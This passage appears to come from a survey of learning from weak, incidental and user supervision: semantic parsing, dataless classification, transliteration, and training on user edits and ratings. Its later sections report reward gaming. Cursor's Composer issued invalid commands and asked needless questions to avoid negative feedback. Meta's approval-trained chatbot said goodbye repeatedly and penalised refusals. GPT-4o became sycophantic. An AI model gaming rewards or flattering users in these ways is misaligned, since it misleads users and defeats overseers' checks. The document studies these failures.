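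In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) finds another exponential gap when later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. If each step preserves a fraction η of the evidence about what came before, only η^k remains after k steps. In an example of a 50-stage semiconductor process with η = 0.85 and 10,000 tested wafers, final tests can trace faults back only about 47 stages. Testing ten times as many wafers would add about 14 stages. Emadi explains that Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because the coverage requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps.

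How well this describes programs depends on their operations. Arithmetic often carries an early mistake through to the answer, but an operation such as `largest` can hide it. For example, a program that looks up the largest neighbour of Colorado instead of Texas still returns New Mexico, because it is the largest neighbour of both.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a much smaller gap, a factor of about n / log n in the number of labelled examples needed to check chains of n steps in which no step is redundant. An experiment with 20-step chains found a ratio of 6.7, close to 20 / ln 20. That ratio is also compatible with the polynomial factor found by Jia and colleagues, so it doesn't show which analysis fits real reasoning better.

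A model can also learn to judge steps from verdicts on outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to mark each step of a solution right or wrong, then judge whether the whole solution was correct. The reward depended only on the final judgement. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Another version of the model, tuned to follow instructions, improved less, from 63.8 to 77.7.

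Their explanation is that a model has to check the steps if it can't judge the outcome otherwise. They derive a minimum for the amount of information about the steps in its written reasoning:

`information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty from judging errors − uncertainty left once the steps are known`

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and the model can't tell them apart before reasoning, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model misjudges 10% of outcomes, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are right leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. This is a weak guarantee, since recording which of ten steps are right could take up to 10 bits. The experimental improvement is much stronger evidence than the bound.

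The theory also predicts less improvement when correct steps don't reliably lead to success. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains when the model judged the actions of AI agents. Its average accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### The difficulty of finding a success

Most of these theorems concern how much information the data contain, and assume that the learner can find whatever fits the data best. In the digit problem, a response based on M images could come from up to 10^M combinations of labels. In the experiments with three digits and unknown weights, one system reached 61% accuracy when it considered every combination and 27% when it considered only the five most probable. With four digits, considering every combination was infeasible.

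Wang and colleagues also assume that the hidden labels are independent and leave structured labels to future work. The symbols in a program constrain one another, so the analogy with digits is weaker, but these constraints also help the search. Type rules, for example, exclude many combinations before a parser runs any program.

A learner that generates its own attempts also has no successful examples until it produces one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) analyses a problem much like the hidden code and proves that ordinary reinforcement learning with only a final reward needs exponentially many attempts, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^H and failures give the learner almost no direction. The paper's method starts some attempts from the opening part of an earlier solution, which leaves fewer choices to guess.

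Pretraining can avoid this problem if it gives correct outputs a reasonable probability. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that outcome rewards require the whole correct output to have a reasonable probability, while process rewards require only that the model can often produce the next correct token after a partly correct response. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of 20 tokens right would produce the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, but it would often receive useful feedback on a single token.

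Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model never succeeds at a task, in this case finding a path through a graph. They tried methods that add intermediate rewards, encourage more varied attempts or assign credit more precisely. None of these worked when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set, without changing the learning algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original task. Liang, Jordan and Klein's parser probably benefited in a similar way, since it could start with the minority of questions for which it already found a correct response.

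## Supervision signals already present in data

Some tasks produce no output that can be executed. A learner can't query a database to check whether a Russian word is the right spelling of "Hussein", for example, so it needs other evidence. Roth and his co-authors found several kinds in ordinary text and reference works.

| Task | Input | Signal | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transliterating names | English and Russian news | Matching names become frequent at the same times | Judge whether a Russian word spells an English name |
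| Dataless classification | A document and a list of category names | Which Wikipedia articles contain the same words | Choose the nearest category |
| Linking names to entities | A name and the words around it | Hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors added | Rank the pages the name could refer to |
| Constraint-driven learning | Unlabelled text, such as citations | Rules that any coherent output obeys | Label the parts of the text |

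### Matching names across languages

Transliterating a name means writing it in another alphabet so that it sounds about the same. A model usually learns this from a long list of name pairs, which many languages lack. In *Weakly Supervised Named Entity Transliteration and Discovery from Multilingual Comparable Corpora*, Klementiev and Roth (2006) replaced most of the list with news articles. They paired Russian articles from 2001 to 2005 with the English stories they loosely translated. Mentions of "Hussein" and its Russian form peak together, most sharply around the start of the Iraq war, while mentions of "Russia" follow a different pattern over time.

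Timing alone is too weak a signal because words about the same events have similar frequency curves. Roth notes that the curve for "Hussein" can look much like the one for "Iraq", and Klementiev and Roth give "Taliban" and "Afghanistan" as another example. Sound easily separates these words once the learner knows which letters correspond in the two languages, but at the start it knows little about those correspondences.

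The algorithm therefore combines the two signals. A simple classifier first learns from 20 known pairs which short strings match, such as "ow" and "au" in "Powell" and the Russian "Pauel". For each English name, the classifier then lists the 30 Russian candidates that sound most similar, and the algorithm picks the one with the closest timing. If the timing is close enough, the pair becomes a training example for the next round. In the first round, the correct spelling of "Forsyth" ranked only 24th by sound but had the closest timing. By the eighth round, the classifier ranked it first.

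This resembles the AGGRESSIVE loop, except that it uses timing instead of the database's response. Matching by sound alone found about 38% of the right spellings for 727 names that an expert had matched by hand, compared with 41% for timing alone and 63% for the two together.

The method still needs enough known pairs to start from. Starting with 80 pairs instead of 20 improved only the early rounds, but with five pairs the model never improved. The timing signal was also unusually clean because the Russian articles were translations of the English ones. When Klementiev and Roth shifted the Russian articles by a random number of days, accuracy from timing alone fell from 41% to 12% or less.

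### Classifying by the name of the category

People can sort messages into "baseball" and "politics" without seeing any examples, because they know what the names mean. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, built a classifier on the same principle and called the approach dataless classification:

`category of d = arg min over i of ‖φ(lᵢ) − φ(d)‖`

Here d is the document, lᵢ is the name of category i, and φ turns any text into a list of numbers. The double bars denote the distance between two lists, so the formula picks the category whose name is nearest to the document. Each number in the list corresponds to one Wikipedia article and measures how strongly the text's words are associated with that article. A message about pitchers and innings can be close to "baseball" without containing that word, because all three words appear in the same articles.

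In ten tests that each used two newsgroups, the method averaged 85.3% accuracy with no labelled messages, compared with 71.7% for a classifier trained on ten labelled messages. When φ recorded only the words themselves, accuracy fell to 65.7%, so the result depended heavily on Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues also let classifiers label further messages and retrain on the confident cases, which raised accuracy to 92.7%, about the same as training on 100 labelled messages (92.4%).

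*On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* (Song and Roth, 2014) extended the method to categories arranged in a hierarchy. This kind of retraining raised the average F1 score from 0.682 to 0.837, slightly above the 0.825 of a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled documents. Wikipedia also links its articles on the same subject in different languages, such as "Basketball" and the Italian "Pallacanestro". These links make it possible to compare documents in other languages with English category names, which *Cross-Lingual Dataless Classification for Many Languages* tests on 88 languages.

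Chang and colleagues edited some of the category names by hand, expanding "mac" to "macintosh apple" and adding "discount" to "for sale". But the names don't have to be perfect. If every document is closer to the ideal centre of its own category than to any other centre by at least a margin γ, each name can be up to γ/2 away from its category's ideal centre without changing any classification.

The method fails when a category's contents don't match its name. For example, the words that best separated a newsgroup on Christianity from one on religion in general included "nntp" (a protocol for newsgroup messages) and "rutgers" (a university), which an encyclopedia wouldn't associate with either subject.

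### Hyperlinks as labels

"Clinton" can refer to Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton or the Clinton Nuclear Generating Station, among others. When Wikipedia editors link the word to a page, they record which meaning is correct in that context. Researchers can train a model on these links to rank the possible pages for a name, then apply it to text that has no links.

The editors added the links to help readers, so the researchers did not have to annotate the data themselves. But the links form a ready-made training set that ordinary supervised learning can use directly. Roth distinguishes incidental from distant supervision on the grounds that a complete training set never exists under incidental supervision. That distinction therefore fits transliteration better than this case.

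Most medical knowledge bases have no such links. Roth describes a method that instead uses the small share of concepts that appear in more than one knowledge base. The overlapping or related entries provide enough evidence to train a ranking model.

### Models that correct one another

Comparing two models trained for different tasks can sometimes help reveal mistakes in either one. *A Joint Model for Extended Semantic Role Labeling* (Srikumar and Roth, 2011) combined a model that finds the role each phrase plays for a verb with one that finds the relation each preposition expresses. In one test sentence, market conditions "led to the cancellation" of an exchange. The preposition model labeled "to" as marking a location, as in "went to Paris", while the verb model correctly labeled the cancellation as the result of the conditions.

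A constraint rules out this combination of labels. Integer linear programming, which the 2010 parser also used, then finds the highest-scoring pair of outputs that satisfies all the constraints. Here it kept the verb label and corrected the preposition's label to end condition.

The verb model's F1 score rose modestly, from 76.2 to 77.1, as did the preposition model's accuracy, from 67.8% to 68.4%. When the preposition model had learned from a different kind of text, its accuracy rose more, from 53.3% to 56.2%. Srikumar and Roth did not retrain either model, but they used 500 sentences with both kinds of label to put the two models' scores on a common scale. They also derived most of the constraints from text with both kinds of label, so the method still needed some joint annotation, though less than before.

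Constraint-driven learning goes further by using the corrected outputs as training data. *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) applies it to dividing citations into fields such as author, title and date. In one citation, a model trained on 30 labelled citations ran the author's name into the title and labelled the "C" in "C programming language" as an editor. With the added rule that a field can change only at a punctuation mark, the same model divided the citation correctly.

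Some correct answers break the rules, so the algorithm penalizes violations instead of forbidding them:

`score(x, y) = λ · F(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖ dₖ(x, y)`

In this formula, x is the citation and y is a possible labelling. The first term is the model's score, with weights λ and features F. In the second term, dₖ is roughly the number of labels that would have to change to satisfy rule k, and ρₖ is the penalty for each change. The algorithm uses the combined score to label 1,000 unlabelled citations, retrains the model on the results and repeats this five times. After each round, it mixes a little of the original model back in to keep errors from building up.

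| Training with 20 labelled citations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled citations only | 70.1% |
| Rules applied to the finished model's output | 81.1% |
| Also retraining on unlabelled citations, without the rules | 84.0% |
| Using the rules during retraining as well | 86.1% |

With the rules, unlabelled text and 20 labelled citations, accuracy was 86.1%, the same as with 300 labelled citations and no rules. Most of the gain came from applying the rules to the output. Using them during training added only about two points with 20 labelled citations, but about five points with five.

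*Joint Semantic Analysis with Document-Level Cross-Task Coherence Rewards* (2020) combines the outputs of two language-analysis models into one graph for each document, then trains the models using the graph's coherence score as a reward.

### Judging a signal before training on it

Researchers usually find out whether a signal helps by training on it, which is expensive when there are many signals to compare. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, proposed a measure called PABI that estimates the benefit in advance. In its practical form, it is

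`PABI = √(1 − H / ln|C|)`

C is the set of all possible rules for labelling inputs, and |C| is the number of rules. Without any signal, every rule is equally likely, and the uncertainty (entropy) is ln|C|. H is the uncertainty that remains given the signal. PABI ranges from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for one that identifies the correct rule.

PABI puts very different signals on one scale. Suppose a task has ten possible labels for each word. If half the labels are missing, PABI is √0.5, or about 0.71. If half are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine labels, it is about 0.47. Both datasets contain the same number of correct labels, but in the second the learner can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Someone who has marked only some of the names in a text should therefore leave the other words unlabelled instead of marking them "not a name". He et al. cite an earlier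 experiment that supports this.

For data from another source, PABI also requires an estimate of how often the source's labels would be wrong for the target task. Making this estimate takes one trained model per dataset, so researchers would train 20 models instead of 100 to match ten sources with ten target tasks.

He and colleagues compared PABI with the improvement each signal actually produced:

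| Task | Signals | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 18 types of named entity | Missing, noisy or related labels, and mixtures | 0.92 |
| Finding people's names in tweets | Three other datasets | 0.96 |
| Answering questions about a passage | Five other datasets | 0.99 to 1.00 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the improvements rose in a straight line with PABI. The two highest correlations come from only three and five datasets, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Still, PABI did far better than comparing the datasets' vocabularies, which gave negative correlations on both tasks.

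PABI can overestimate how much a signal will help when one label dominates. In the first task, 88% of words belonged to no entity, and a signal with a PABI of 0.90 produced a relative improvement of only 0.70. PABI may also predict poorly when the learner already has plenty of labelled data. It measures how much information a signal contains, but not whether a learning algorithm can extract it.

### What pretraining absorbed

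Language-model pretraining also needs no annotation, since the words to be predicted serve as the labels. Roth points out that spelling correctors had long relied on a similar idea. Their developers assumed that edited newspapers use words such as "accept" and "except" correctly, so the correctors could learn from the surrounding words which one belongs. Pretraining extends this use of context to every word.

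A large language model can now classify a document from the category names alone, or write "Hussein" in Russian, without a separate system for either task. Translation is the clearest example of how such abilities can come from incidental signals. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training text of PaLM, a Google language model that nobody had deliberately trained to translate. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a sentence alongside its translation, but they yielded more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages.

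Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM without these pairs. When translating widely used languages into English, a model with 1 billion parameters lost an average of 7.4 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. A model with 8 billion parameters lost 2 to 3 points in several tests. Larger models may therefore depend less on such pairs, although the researchers did not repeat the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters.

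More recent experiments show which bilingual text matters. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents reduced the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, 10% to 17% of the bilingual text, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the text that merely switches between languages, 72% of the total, raised it to just 12.4. Timing also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model given all the translated text at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out.

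Pretraining has not made other signals unnecessary, in Roth's view. In the introduction to the 2023 tutorial by Yin and colleagues, Roth lists tasks that still need supervision, including:

- matching a model's behaviour to human expectations
- checking whether evidence supports a piece of text
- sorting documents into an organization's own categories, such as medical ones
- naming events in images
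- retrieving text, images and video.

An organization's private categories are a particularly strong example, because public text may never explain them.

The tutorial also argues that some incidental signals are hard for language models to pick up. News timing is probably one, since the pattern appears only in counts of mentions across many documents. Another is information that people rarely write down, such as how long everyday activities last. The tutorial's solution is to search for sentences like "I played basketball for 2 hours" and turn them into training examples about duration. Its assessment of language models dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable.

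Language models can also produce supervision signals. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (2025) collects what it calls "incidental programs" for mathematics questions from a model's own outputs, and simplifies the questions to obtain more correct programs. The method still required annotating a small set of examples first, because smaller models could not carry out the necessary steps without them.

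## Feedback from people who use the system

Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2010 that any user could supply the verdicts, but their experiments used stored answers instead of users. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, put a parser online and let people judge its answers. Users asked questions about a database of academic papers, and the parser translated each question into SQL.

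### A parser that learned online

The parser's initial training data contained no questions from users. Iyer and colleagues wrote 22 templates that pair an English pattern with an SQL pattern, generated 640 examples from them, and expanded these to 1,746 by swapping in paraphrases. Then, for each question a user asked, the parser generated a query, the database ran it, and the user judged the result. If the user accepted it, the question and query joined the training set, much as in AGGRESSIVE. If not, a paid crowd worker who knew SQL wrote the correct query, which joined the training set instead. The parser therefore didn't learn directly from rejections, which were used only to identify questions that needed annotation.

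The experiment had three stages, and Iyer and colleagues retrained the parser between them. In each stage, ten new users asked at least ten questions each. Users accepted 25% of the results in the first stage, 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third, so the share of questions that needed a hand-written query fell from three-quarters to a little over a third. With roughly 100 questions per stage, the last increase could be partly chance. The improvement also can't be attributed entirely to the users' verdicts, because the training set included the crowd worker's queries too.

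A wrong result can look plausible, such as a list of papers from every year of a conference when the user asked only for 2016. To help users judge results, the website highlighted the names and dates it had recognized and, when it could, showed another question that would produce the same query. Users could choose "correct", "wrong result", "wrong types" (for a misread name), "incomplete result" or "can't tell". Iyer and colleagues counted "incomplete result" as a success because it meant that the query was right but the database lacked some of the data.

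In the last stage, users rejected 6.1% of the correct queries and accepted 6.3% of the incorrect ones. This gives a J of about 0.88 on the scale Rad and colleagues used for noisy checks, where 1 is perfect. But 22.3% of all queries failed to run, and hardly anyone would mistake those for correct. If the 6.3% includes them, users accepted perhaps one in six of the incorrect queries that ran. The users were computer science graduate students, who probably judge such results better than most people.

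Iyer and colleagues also simulated perfect users on GeoQuery to see how the retraining schedule affects the need for annotation. When they retrained after every 150 questions, 70.2% of the questions needed a hand-written query. Retraining after every 50 reduced this to 54.3%, because the parser had less time to repeat its mistakes.

### Judging a translation by its answer

Sometimes the answer depends on a component whose output the user never sees. If someone asks a database question in German, the system may need to translate it before parsing it, but the user cares only whether the answer is right. Riezler, Simianer and Haas (2014), in *Response-based Learning for Grounded Machine Translation*, used the correctness of the answer to train a translation system. The feedback came from GeoQuery and its stored programs, so this experiment also simulated the user.

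One example is the German sentence "Nenne prominente Erhebungen in den USA", a translation of "Name prominent elevations in the USA". "Erhebung" can mean either an elevation or a survey. Translating it back as "Give prominent surveys in the US" leads to a wrong answer or none, while "Give prominent heights in the US" can lead to the right one, although it shares few words with the original English.

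The system translates a question, and a parser turns the translation into a program. If the program returns the right answer, the learner treats the translation as correct and looks for a high-scoring translation that fails; otherwise, it looks for one that succeeds. It then moves the weights toward the successful translation and away from the failed one, as in Goldwasser and Roth's card-game algorithm. The full version also favours successful translations that resemble a human translation.

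| Training signal | F1, parser trained on all questions | F1, parser trained without the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general web text | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| Database verdicts | 66.8 | 64.1 |
| Human translations | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Both | 78.2 | 68.9 |

In the first column, the parser had already seen the test questions in English, so a perfect translation would always earn credit. The second column is more realistic. Riezler and colleagues note in their slides that the advantage there of using both signals over human translations alone was not statistically significant. Verdicts alone helped less than human translations in both columns.

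### Learning from logged verdicts

Riezler's next experiment used feedback from real people. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked with OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. Its answers are hard for users to judge because, for example, the database lists 951 hotels in Paris, too many for a user to count. Lawrence and Riezler therefore turned each program into a few plain statements about details such as the town it searches and the kind of place it looks for, and users marked each statement right or wrong.

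This is not strictly response-driven learning, because the users judged the program's content instead of its response. But their judgments show which part is wrong, and this largely solves the fault assignment problem. Nine users judged 995 programs, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per program and about four and a half hours in total.

The new parser learned later from a log of these verdicts. The log contains a verdict on only one program per question, the one that the old parser showed. Unlike the parser in the 2010 loop, the new parser cannot try other programs and get feedback on them.

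The usual correction is to divide each reward by the probability that the old system would show that output. If it showed an output a tenth of the time, each reward for that output counts ten times, which makes up for the times it wasn't shown. But the old parser always showed its top program, so every program in the log had a probability of 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. All other programs had a probability of 0 and have no rewards to reweight.

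Without a correction, training would maximize this score over the n logged programs:

`plain score = (R₁p₁ + … + Rₙpₙ) / n`

Here Rₜ is 1 if users accepted program t and 0 if they did not, and pₜ is the probability that the new parser gives it. A wrong program adds nothing to the score, however likely it is, so training has no reason to make it less likely. Lawrence and Riezler instead divide by the total probability of the logged programs:

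`reweighted score = (R₁p₁ + … + Rₙpₙ) / (p₁ + … + pₙ)`

Suppose the log contains a right program for one question and a wrong program for another, and compare two new parsers:

| | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right program | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the wrong program | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plain score | 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 | 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 |
| Reweighted score | 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9 |

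Parser B is better because it leaves more probability for a different program on the second question, but only the reweighted score reflects this. Reweighting still doesn't identify the right program for that question. It also depends only on relative probabilities, so a parser that gave the two programs probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 would score 0.9 too.

Neural networks train on small batches, while the denominator covers the whole log. Lawrence and Riezler therefore calculate it with slightly older weights and refresh it about four times per pass through the data. Between refreshes it is a constant, which scales the updates but doesn't directly push down the wrong programs. They acknowledge that this loses the formal justification and rely on the results:

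| Further training | F1 with 995 human-judged programs | F1 with 22,765 simulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Ordinary supervised training on fully accepted programs | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain score | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reweighted score | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Verdicts on parts of programs | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Verdicts on parts, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

Human feedback produced a real but small gain of about one point. The simulated log was 23 times as large as the human one and had no mistakes, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in gains comes from human error. Judgments of individual parts helped more than reweighting did in the simulation, and simply training on accepted programs came within 1.2 points of the best method.

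### Corrections in words

Users often explain what went wrong. In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) tried to learn from replies such as "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". Such a reply gives more information than a right-or-wrong judgment, and the user doesn't need to know the answer or the query language. But the learner has to work out what the correction means, which is another semantic parsing problem.

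Labutov and colleagues train two parsers together. The task parser sees only the question, while the feedback parser also sees the correction. Both assign probabilities to programs for the original question, and the learner looks for a program with a high product:

`P(program) ∝ P_task(program | question) × P_feedback(program | question, correction)`

Suppose the task parser gives two programs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the feedback parser, using the user's correction, gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying each program's two probabilities gives 0.06 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the learner chooses the second program and trains both parsers on it. It samples candidates instead of comparing every program, and rejects any that match the program the user just corrected.

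The two parsers could also agree by ignoring the corrections. To prevent this, Labutov and colleagues first trained both on 300 questions with hand-written programs. They then used up to 1,700 questions with corrections, from 4,321 that crowd workers wrote while imagining themselves in a conversation.

The resulting parser did better on new questions than versions that ignored the corrections, and its lead grew with more data. Training with only the information that the first program was wrong helped much less. All the versions recovered more than 80% of the hidden programs for their training questions, which means that many of those programs could be recovered without the corrections. The corrections helped most on hard questions, where users had several things to fix.

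### Acceptance and edits in coding products

Companies now train language models on the reactions of people at work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

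`0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25`

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor avoids most of the logging problem by releasing each new version to users and collecting new reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

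In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to avoid negative feedback without doing better work. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because users can't reject code it hasn't written. Engineers noticed both behaviours and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users than in a simulated environment,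 but the second trick shows that a model can benefit when users give no feedback.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the code programmers finally write, whether or not they accepted its suggestion. The system, at the Chinese company Tencent, records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, the code now between those two pieces becomes the target output. Another language model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, and a filter removes faulty or unsafe code. Some examples have an empty target, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

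This signal fits Roth's definition of incidental supervision unusually well, because programmers write the code for their own purposes. It also gives the learner a complete target, so ordinary supervised training is enough. With 50,000 examples, acceptance at Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months of improvements to the method. Among outside users, it was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the new one. The model also wrote a larger share of the code, so the new model was not just more selective. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick workaround instead of a good solution.

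*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training a model to produce the user's edited text, treating that text as preferable to the model's version, or treating the amount of editing as a quantity to minimize.

### Follow-up messages

People who talk to a chatbot rarely edit its answer, but their next message often reveals what was wrong with it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model itself interpret that message. Like the teacher in SERL-SQL, the model recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer with the user's reply added to its input, but here the change alone determines the update:

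`advantage of a token = log(probability given the reply / probability without it)`

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, wants only "yes" or "no", and complains about getting a full sentence. If the complaint lowers the probability of a superfluous word from 0.8 to 0.2, the word's advantage is log(0.25), or about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. Labutov and colleagues needed a separate parser to interpret feedback, but a modern language model can already do this itself.

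Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of another model. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard technical questions. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models whose token probabilities were unavailable, so the method could not correct for how likely those models were to give each answer.

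Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained on the rewrites. Including the complaint in the instructions for the rewrite helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Feedback was also hard to detect in whole conversations, where GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had identified as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

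### When users reward what pleases them

Praise was particularly unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that it was rare, and that users tended to praise models for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In one of the two collections they studied, many requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage the model to continue.

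Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of training a model for user approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

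| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and while the user was still talking. The predictor also penalized justified refusals, because users seldom gave them hearts. Yet its scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, so the problem was mainly in what hearts measure.

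In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI does not report testing each change's effect on sycophancy separately, so the ratings are a likely contributor but have not been shown to be the only cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,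 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway, partly because users liked it in an advance trial. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

### Which reactions check the result

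A user's reaction is similar to a check of correctness when the user would react differently to an output that was wrong but just as pleasant to read. Whether they would depends largely on what they did with the output before reacting.

| Reaction | What the user has usually done | What the reaction can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an error after running code | Tried the output | Faults that this run did not trigger |
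| Keeping or rewriting code | Worked with the output | Later bugs and poor workarounds |
| Marking a database answer right or wrong | Compared it with the question | Errors in facts the user doesn't know |
| Accepting a suggestion | Read it briefly | Code that looks right but fails |
| Giving a thumbs-up or a heart | Read the message | Errors in a friendly or agreeable answer |

The first three are close to the verdicts that Clarke and colleagues had in mind, although kept code is weaker evidence than it seems, because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, before many bugs appear. Acceptance falls between these verdicts and approval, because it measures whether a suggestion looks useful. Hearts and thumbs-up ratings mostly measure approval. A thumbs-down is more informative, since it usually means that something went wrong, but users may also give one to a true answer they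 dislike.

Ratings can still favour good answers on average, which would give them a positive J. But users tend to approve of warmth and agreement, so the ratings err in a pattern that a model can learn, like the faulty checks that Egashira and colleagues studied. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this. The warning came from a separate helpfulness score at Meta and from expert testers' doubts at OpenAI, neither of which depended on users' approval.

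## How far weak feedback replaces full supervision

Even a perfectly reliable verdict gives a learner less information than a correct program. To measure how much this lowers accuracy, researchers have to train the same model on the same questions twice, once with programs and once with responses. Otherwise a better parser can hide the effect of a weaker signal. For example, Liang, Jordan and Klein's 2011 parser matched fully supervised parsers, but it also represented programs differently. Clarke and colleagues kept the model and the questions fixed and found an accuracy gap of about seven points.

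A fair comparison would also give training on answers and training on programs the same annotation budget. If answers cost half as much as programs, a team could label twice as many questions with answers, and the extra questions might make up for the weaker signal. The test should score programs as well as answers, because a spurious program can return the right answer on the test database and fail on another. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

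### Programs and answers on Freebase

*The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) came closer than most studies to measuring how far weak feedback can replace full supervision. Five annotators who knew Freebase reviewed the 5,810 questions in WebQuestions and produced programs for 4,737 of them in SPARQL, a query language for databases of linked facts. The other questions were ambiguous, such as "where did romans go?", or asked for something Freebase couldn't supply.

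Yih and colleagues then trained the most accurate published system for WebQuestions on the same 3,098 questions in two ways, once from answers and once from programs. The system builds a program by picking an entity from the question, then a chain of relations leading from that entity to the answer, then any further conditions. When it learns from answers, each candidate program is scored by how well its response overlaps with the stored answer, and the system learns to rank high-scoring candidates first. When it learns from programs, the scores are the same, except that any candidate inconsistent with the annotated program gets zero. The annotated programs therefore only removed spurious candidates.

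| Training signal | Precision | Recall | Average F1 | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 67.3 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 58.8% |
| Programs | 70.9 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 63.9% |

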